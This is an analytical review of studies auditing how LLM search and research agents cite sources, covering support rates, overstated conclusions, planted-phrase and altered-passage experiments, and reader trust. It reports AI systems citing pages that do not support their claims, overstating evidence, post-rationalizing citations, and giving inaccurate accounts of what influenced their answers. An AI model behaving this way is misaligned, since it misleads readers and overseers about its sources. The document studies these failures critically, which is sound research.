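The last column is calculated from the two before it. For GPT-5.4, 93.7% of citations were relevant and 47.7% supported their sentences, so at least 46.0% of all citations, or 49% of the relevant ones, were relevant but did not support their sentences. The true share would be higher if the judge rated any citations as supporting their sentences but not relevant.

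By these ratings, between a fifth and just over half of the relevant citations from the 11 commercial models failed to support their sentences. A high relevance score was also a poor predictor of support. GPT-5.4, for example, ranked second of the 14 models for relevance but tenth for support.

The figures for the three open models (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B) deserve less weight, because these models produced a usable cited report for only 17% to 40% of questions. The sample may also be smaller than 130 questions, because all the published success rates are multiples of one thirtieth and several, such as 83.3%, are impossible with 130. If each model was asked only 30 questions, Pixtral Large's figures are based on five reports.

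### How much of the gap comes from the method?

The 5,000-character limit on page text, roughly 800 words, should do little harm to the relevance ratings, since the opening of a page usually reveals its topic. It would do much more harm to support ratings, because a supporting date or number can appear anywhere on the page. Onweller and colleagues mention the limit only for relevance and don't say whether they also applied it to support. If they did, their support scores could be far too low. Goo and colleagues warn that checking only the opening of a passage inflates the unsupported rate "severalfold".

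A second choice is which sentences a citation at the end of a passage applies to. Suppose an answer reads "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. Gustave Eiffel's company built it. It stands 330 metres tall", with one citation at the end. Onweller and colleagues apply that citation to all three sentences, while Liu and colleagues apply it only to the last.

| Rule | Cites P2, which gives only the height | Cites P5, which gives all three facts |
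|---|---|---|
| Citation covers all three sentences | relevance 3/3, support 1/3 | relevance 3/3, support 3/3 |
| Citation covers the last sentence only | precision 1/1, recall 1/3 | precision 1/1, recall 1/3 |

With P5, counting only the last sentence penalizes two sentences whose evidence is in a linked source. Neither rule suits every writer, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a citation's scope is often ambiguous.

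Onweller and colleagues also count uncertain cases as failures. They judge each source alone, which penalizes sentences that combine sources like P1 and P2. Research reports often contain such sentences.

These choices lower support much more than relevance, so they probably account for some of the gap between the two. They explain the differences between models less well, because the same rules applied to every model. But they would still lower support more for a model that usually puts one citation at the end of a paragraph than for a model that cites every sentence.

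### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, or requests to search tools, that two models could make. The table shows the share of citations whose facts were supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
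| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Relevance stayed above 92% throughout, but support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper's reported "42%" drop is the average of these two. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came as the number of calls rose from 2 to 10.

The samples appear to be small. For example, Claude's figures at ten calls exactly match 36 relevant and 29 supported citations out of 39. With so few citations, the differences between neighbouring rows mean little. Claude's overall decline is also uncertain, but GPT-5.4's is too large to be chance.

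Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model confuses its sources when it has too many. But an agent that searches more probably also makes more specific claims and writes more sentences that combine several pages. A judge who sees one page at a time would then fail more sentences, even if the model had not confused its sources.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that combining sources is difficult. They studied three open-source research systems in which some agents search and summarize, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. An LLM judge compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. It found mistakes in 0.9% of sentences in MS-Agent's summaries, which each cover a single page, and in 62.0% of sentences in the summaries from Nvidia's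 AI-Q, which each cover all the pages found by a search. The two systems also use different models (MS-Agent runs on OpenAI's GPT-5 models), so the number of pages may not explain the whole difference.

The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. In about 69% of those cases, the material it had received fully supported the sentence, but the citations were missing or incomplete. In the other 31%, nothing it had received fully supported the sentence. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and gave it original snippets instead of notes, which raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points.

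Sometimes no available passage supports a claim. When Goo and colleagues gave models a fixed set of passages, most of the truly unsupported claims had no support in the other passages either.

### Failure types in ten models

In *Verified Misguidance*, the largest of these audits, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects from medicine to bicycles. They put each question to ten models from five companies between 26 March and 9 April 2026. They then downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o-mini compare 761,495 citations with the text they were meant to support.

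| Label | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page contains the claim. | 61.2% |
| Amplified | The answer makes the claim more certain or more general than the page does. | 7.1% |
| Contradicted | The page says the opposite. | 1.1% |
| Misattributed | The page has related material, but the claim belongs to another context. | 6.1% |
| Fabricated | The page does not contain the claim. | 24.5% |

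The headline failure rate of 30.6% includes only the last two labels. Adding exaggerations and contradictions raises it to 38.8%. Contradictions were rare, as in the audit of Gemini's video citations, where the main faults were added details and overstatement.

The label "fabricated" is misleading. The judge is instructed to apply it both to pages on an entirely different topic and to pages on the right topic that don't contain the claim, so it combines irrelevant citations with relevant ones that don't support the claim. The claim may still be true. In one case, Grok correctly described the design of an image-recognition program but cited a tutorial that didn't include those details.

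Another case looks like an error by the judge. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with COVID-19 survived, citing a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page. Seo and colleagues treat this claim as fabricated because the percentage isn't on the page. But the page gives estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which work out to a survival rate of about 99.4%. An AIS rater could accept the citation, since a source can support a claim that requires simple arithmetic.

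The next table gives the results by model. The second column is the share of citations labeled misattributed or fabricated, and the last column is the share of cited answers with at least one such citation.

| Model | Citations without support | Unsuitable sources | Answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 62.9% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 56.4% |
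| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 87.8% |
| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 87.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 40.5% | 24.8% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.2% | 85.7% |

Claude's low failure rates need particular caution. The researchers took the Claude text to be checked from a field called "cited_text", which appears to hold words from the source, not from Claude's answer. In one of their examples, the sentence attributed to Claude matches a fitness company's blog almost word for word, including the phrase "a recipe for injury". If this is typical, the judge was mostly comparing source pages with their own text. Without the two Claude models, the overall failure rate rises from 30.6% to about 36%.

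For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity models, Seo and colleagues checked the last two sentences before each citation. They call this conservative because it won't miss the supported claim, but it may cause the opposite problem. If a citation belongs only to the second sentence, it can fail because it doesn't support the first. Page length was less of a concern than in Onweller and colleagues' study because the limit was 50,000 characters.

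The five models that appear in both studies all had higher failure rates in Onweller and colleagues' test, by 16 to 28 percentage points. Some of that gap comes from exaggerations and contradictions, which only Onweller and colleagues count as failures. The models ranked in nearly the same order in both studies, with Claude Haiku 4.5 best, GPT-5 mini worst and only the two Gemini models swapping places. Claude's lead is therefore probably real, although the size of that lead in the larger study is doubtful.

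### Support from an unsuitable source

Seo and colleagues also score how well each type of source suits each subject, and 27.1% of citations were to an unsuitable type. Claude Haiku 4.5 cited the fitness company's blog on a medical question about exercise after giving blood. The blog contained the claim, but a health agency would have been a better source. Unlike CiteEval's raters, Seo and colleagues didn't check whether the system had retrieved a better one.

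Models whose citations better supported their sentences tended to cite less suitable sources. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions, compared with about 12% for the Claude models. The pattern also holds among the eight models from other companies, so it does not depend on the doubtful Claude figures.

Unsuitable sources were more common in medicine, law and finance (38.3%) than in other subjects (21.1%). Some of this difference comes from the scale, under which a blog always fails in medicine but no type of source can fail on shopping or everyday life.

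These rates cover only the 63% of citations whose pages the researchers could download. Forums and blogs were the hardest to download, so the true share of unsuitable sources may be higher.

When answers contain many citations, even a low failure rate leaves many answers with at least one unsupported citation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a failure rate of 13.1%, but it averaged 12.7 rated citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers had at least one without support. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarizes a similar finding by Wu and colleagues (2025). About 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, while 50% to 90% of responses across seven models were not fully supported.

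### Overstated conclusions in newer models

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (October 2026), Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett audited newer models for a subtler fault, which they call smoothing: drawing conclusions that are stronger than the evidence behind them. In one example, a report concluded that one way of generating images looked more promising than another. A paper it cited found that people preferred the first method's images, but a table in the same paper showed that the method scored lower on an automatic test. The citation is relevant and supports part of the conclusion, but the report left out the lower score.

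Their program extracts a report's main conclusions and searches all its cited documents twice, once for supporting evidence and once for limits and counterevidence. An LLM judge then rates each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers consider a conclusion materially misleading if it scores 3 or more. The ranges below cover four sets of research questions.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 |
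|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| DR Tulu | 59–69% | 7–13% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

These figures can't show whether citations have improved since the spring, because the earlier audits rated ordinary sentences as well as conclusions and compared each with a single page. But the newer GPT and Claude models seem to rarely draw conclusions that have no basis in their sources. At most 1.2% of their conclusions on any set of questions received a score of 5, which includes such cases.

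Singha Roy and colleagues partly blame agents that don't read what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. But Luna had one of the two lowest smoothing rates, so not opening cited pages can't explain the differences between systems.

The number of sources doesn't explain much either. Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, but within the same system, reports that cited more documents didn't overstate more. This is some evidence against more sources alone causing more errors, although this study only observed the amount of searching, while Onweller and colleagues varied it.

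## Does a well-rated citation show that a claim is true or that the model used the source?

Suppose an answer gives the Eiffel Tower's height as 324 metres and cites P6, the old guidebook. An AIS rater has to give the citation a perfect rating for support, because the guidebook does list that height. The claim is out of date, since the official site lists 330 metres, but the rater has no reason to check that site.

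The rating also can't show where the model got the number. The model may have taken it from the guidebook, or it may have produced it from its training and then cited a passage that matched.

### Support, reliability and truth

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality out of AIS. They treat the source as a reference and don't ask raters whether a statement is true. They say evaluators would have to combine AIS with other measures, such as a rating of source quality, to judge truth.

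Rating support separately from source reliability has practical advantages. A rater can judge support by reading the statement and the passage, but needs outside knowledge to judge whether a source is reliable. Separate ratings also help developers decide what to fix. If a system accurately reports an unreliable blog, its developer should improve the search or the choice of sources. If it misreports a reliable site, the problem is in how it writes the answer.

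Raters may also find it harder to agree on reliability, though there is little data. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), experts reviewed 449 answers. More than a third of the answers based on web search cited a source that a reviewer flagged as untrustworthy or irrelevant. But only 82 answers had more than one reviewer, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six of these, too few to estimate agreement. Reviewers also used the same flag for both faults, so some flagged sources may have been reliable but irrelevant.

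Xu and colleagues combine support and source quality in one rating because two sources can support a sentence equally well without being equally credible. Their example is a film script and a physics book.

*ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives good evidence that a source's reliability matters, but its experts rated reliability separately from support. About 500 people with formal training and at least three years' experience in one of 32 fields wrote questions from their own work, then judged the answers that six systems, most of them built on GPT-4, gave to those questions. For each sentence, they rated whether the source supported it, whether the source was reliable and whether the sentence was true, among other things.

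In medicine, about 35% of claims lacked full support, and about 51% had sources that the experts did not rate "reliable". The second figure includes sources rated "somewhat reliable", so it doesn't mean that half of the sources were bad. Reliability depended heavily on where the system searched. One system that used a fixed copy of part of the web answered a question about breast cancer with evidence from a blog comment, while sources found through Google were much more reliable.

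When GPT-4 had to supply web addresses from memory, it chose plausible sites, such as nasa.gov for astronomy, but more than 60% of the time the page's content did not match the claim at all. If support and reliability were combined into a single score, a NASA page that lacks the claim could get the same middling mark as a blog comment that contains it. This is a good reason to record the two separately and combine them only when someone needs a single ranking. CiteEval partly does this, because its raters give a reason for each edit, but the final rating doesn't preserve those reasons.

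Even two good ratings don't establish that a claim is true. The experts marked only just over half of the claims "definitely correct". Malaviya and colleagues suggest that it is hard to be confident about a technical claim in a short time. If specialists are unsure about answers to their own questions, ordinary citation raters have little chance of determining whether a claim is true.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

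*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also helped cause the model to write it. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a passage that says so. The citation looks the same whether the model relied on the passage or already knew the answer and found a passage to match. The paper calls the second case post-rationalization.

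The researchers tested for this with Command R+, a Cohere model designed to cite sources. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, added it to a different passage and asked the question again. A phrase like "Emperor penguin" is not evidence for anything by itself, so they expected a model that relied on the passages' content to ignore it.

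| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model then cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A relevant passage that the answer had not cited | 57% |
| A passage that the answer had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, but their test measures how often a planted phrase attracts a citation, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The test also doesn't show that the answer came from the model's memory. Command R+ writes an answer without citations and then a version with them, so it could take a fact from one passage and cite another because its wording matches the answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment is limited and that the planted phrase might change how the model reaches its answer.

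Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the article on Ledger was still available.

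This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cited sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The control was most useful for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model had cited all of these before the planting and cited 79% to 90% of them somewhere in its answer afterward, so the high rate does not show that the planting caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues used similar passages for their 55% figure without this control, though they did try to match each citation to the original statement.

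The citations may also have moved simply because the model was following the instruction to answer from the passages, and the passage it cited now contained the words. Khan and Bhuyan raise this possibility but did not check any cases by hand.

They also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers. None of the agents resisted the planted words noticeably better than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web questions (5.9% against 2.9%). The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points. However, the agents worked from fixed passages instead of searching for themselves as they had in training.

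### Altering or removing the evidence

Another way to find out whether a model used its sources is to change their content. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) picked a number in an answer, usually a date, replaced it with a false one everywhere in the retrieved passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory.

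Six open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters repeated the original number in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that the researchers could classify. The four larger models attached citations to between 89% and 100% of these answers from memory, about as often as for answers based on the passages.

These rates depend on how the researchers changed the numbers. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept to the original date 4.6% of the time when they moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model should not repeat an absurd date, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate. In an early version of the test, the researchers forgot to change the passages' titles, and the same model's rate was 18.7% instead of 8.2%.

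Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment models could not tell answers from memory apart from answers based on the passages. This result is better evidence that these entailment models fail to detect wrong numbers than that checking support is futile. The researchers had removed the original number from every passage, so no passage agreed with the answers from memory. A competent entailment model should classify a claim with the date 1977 as unsupported by a passage with the date 1952. The researchers' explanation, that a model answering from memory chooses a passage that agrees with its answer and so passes a support check, may well be true of ordinary citations, but it can't explain this result.

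The same experiment shows that a model can use its source and still be wrong. After the researchers altered the passages, one model cited two of them for the claim that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967, a date that an AIS rater would have to accept.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) remove information instead of altering it. They count a piece of information as influential if the model gives the answer it points to when the information is present, but in at most one of four attempts when it is removed. They asked eleven leading models to end each answer by naming what they had relied on. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models disclosed this in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini disclosed it in 71%, but it also credited the suggestion in 65% of cases where the suggestion had made no difference. These results are a reason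 to doubt a model's own account of what it used, though they concern users' suggestions and may not apply to citations of retrieved pages.

Altering a source and removing it can give opposite results about whether a model used it. Suppose a model knows that the Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall and cites P5. It will give the same height without P5, so a removal test finds no influence. But if every passage gave 345 metres, the model might well write 345, and an alteration test would find that it had used them. Such disagreement is apparently common. Abbas and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could give the original number without any passages for 220 of 425 claims, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of those 220.

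Removing a source is also a weaker test when several sources contain the same fact. The engineering database and the blog also give the tower's height, so the answer may stay the same when only P5 is removed, even if the model relied on it.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) looks for the mechanism behind citations inside one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers gave the model each question twice, once with a supporting document and once with an irrelevant one. According to Abbas and colleagues, shallow rules produce the citations, while the model produces the answer separately. That would help explain why four planted words can move a citation without changing the answer.

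### When support is enough

A reader who only wants to know the tower's height may not care whether the model used the source. If the official site gives 330 metres, that is good evidence for the claim either way. People also write down things they know and look for a reference afterwards. Malaviya and colleagues tested similar systems, which find sources only after GPT-4 has written the answer. They call the resulting citations "naturally unfaithful" but consider the approach worthwhile.

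The reply is convincing for a reader who opens the source and can understand it. Abbas and colleagues seem mistaken in objecting that a passage can't confirm a claim it did not produce. If the model could have given the height without the official site, its agreement with the site is, if anything, stronger evidence than a copied number would be. That evidence is weaker if the model learned the height from the same site. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point that a model's agreement corroborates a user's suggestion only if the model would have given the same answer without it.

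A citation can support a claim without showing whether the system will follow its sources in future. Suppose a hospital changes the recommended dose of a drug in its guidelines. A model that had been answering from memory may keep giving the old dose. Its citations would have earned perfect ratings before the change, because its memory matched the guidelines, so those ratings would not have revealed the risk. A developer tracing an error has a similar problem, since the cited passage may not be the one that caused it.

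How the model reached its answer can also matter to an ordinary reader when sources disagree. If a model learned in training that the tower is 324 metres tall, it may cite the guidebook, which gives that height, and ignore the official site, which gives a different one. A rater who sees only the guidebook will find nothing wrong. A CiteEval rater could catch the problem because they also see the other retrieved sources, including the official site. The planting and alteration experiments don't measure how often this happens.

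Wallat and colleagues argue that faithfulness matters most in law and medicine, where documents are complex and readers may struggle to check support. But the iPhone example shows why faithfulness isn't enough on its own, since the document a model used may be wrong, or the model may have misinterpreted it.

### Do readers respond to citation quality?

A supporting citation helps readers check a claim only if they open the source. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants rarely checked citations, although 42% of those who saw any checked at least one. Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or lost trust because of what they saw.

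Random citations seemed to stop raising trust once participants checked them. Answers whose random citations had been checked scored 7.55 out of 10 for trust, about the same as answers with no citations (7.73). This comparison is uncertain because participants checked few answers.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment in which 4,927 US adults read Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding reference links increased participants' trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid links had the same effect as valid ones. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, however, random citations led to less trust than real ones, possibly because a link taken from someone else's question often looks obviously off topic, while an invented link can look right.

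Clicks also mean different things in the two experiments. Li and Aral found that people with more trust in AI search clicked more often and spent less time evaluating the results. A product's click rate is therefore a poor measure of how carefully its users check claims.

Votes between competing answers show a similar pattern. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people who put a question to two anonymous search systems and chose the better answer. For about 800 conversations, an LLM judged whether the cited pages supported the claims. Users tended to prefer answers with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.285, where 0 would mean no association), but they preferred answers with more irrelevant citations almost as strongly (0.273). These are correlations, and users also preferred longer answers, which may contain more citations of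 both kinds.

Researchers seem more discerning. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, they clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 SciArena comparisons and found that researchers slightly preferred answers with more diverse sources but fewer citations. In a separate set of 169 comparisons, annotators with PhD-level training penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. Readers can notice this mismatch without opening any sources, so the penalty doesn't show that the annotators checked whether the sources supported the claims.

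Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their scores predict users' trust or experience of checking claims. Higher trust alone would not be a good result, because invalid links can also raise trust. A study would have to measure whether better-rated citations help people tell true statements from false ones.
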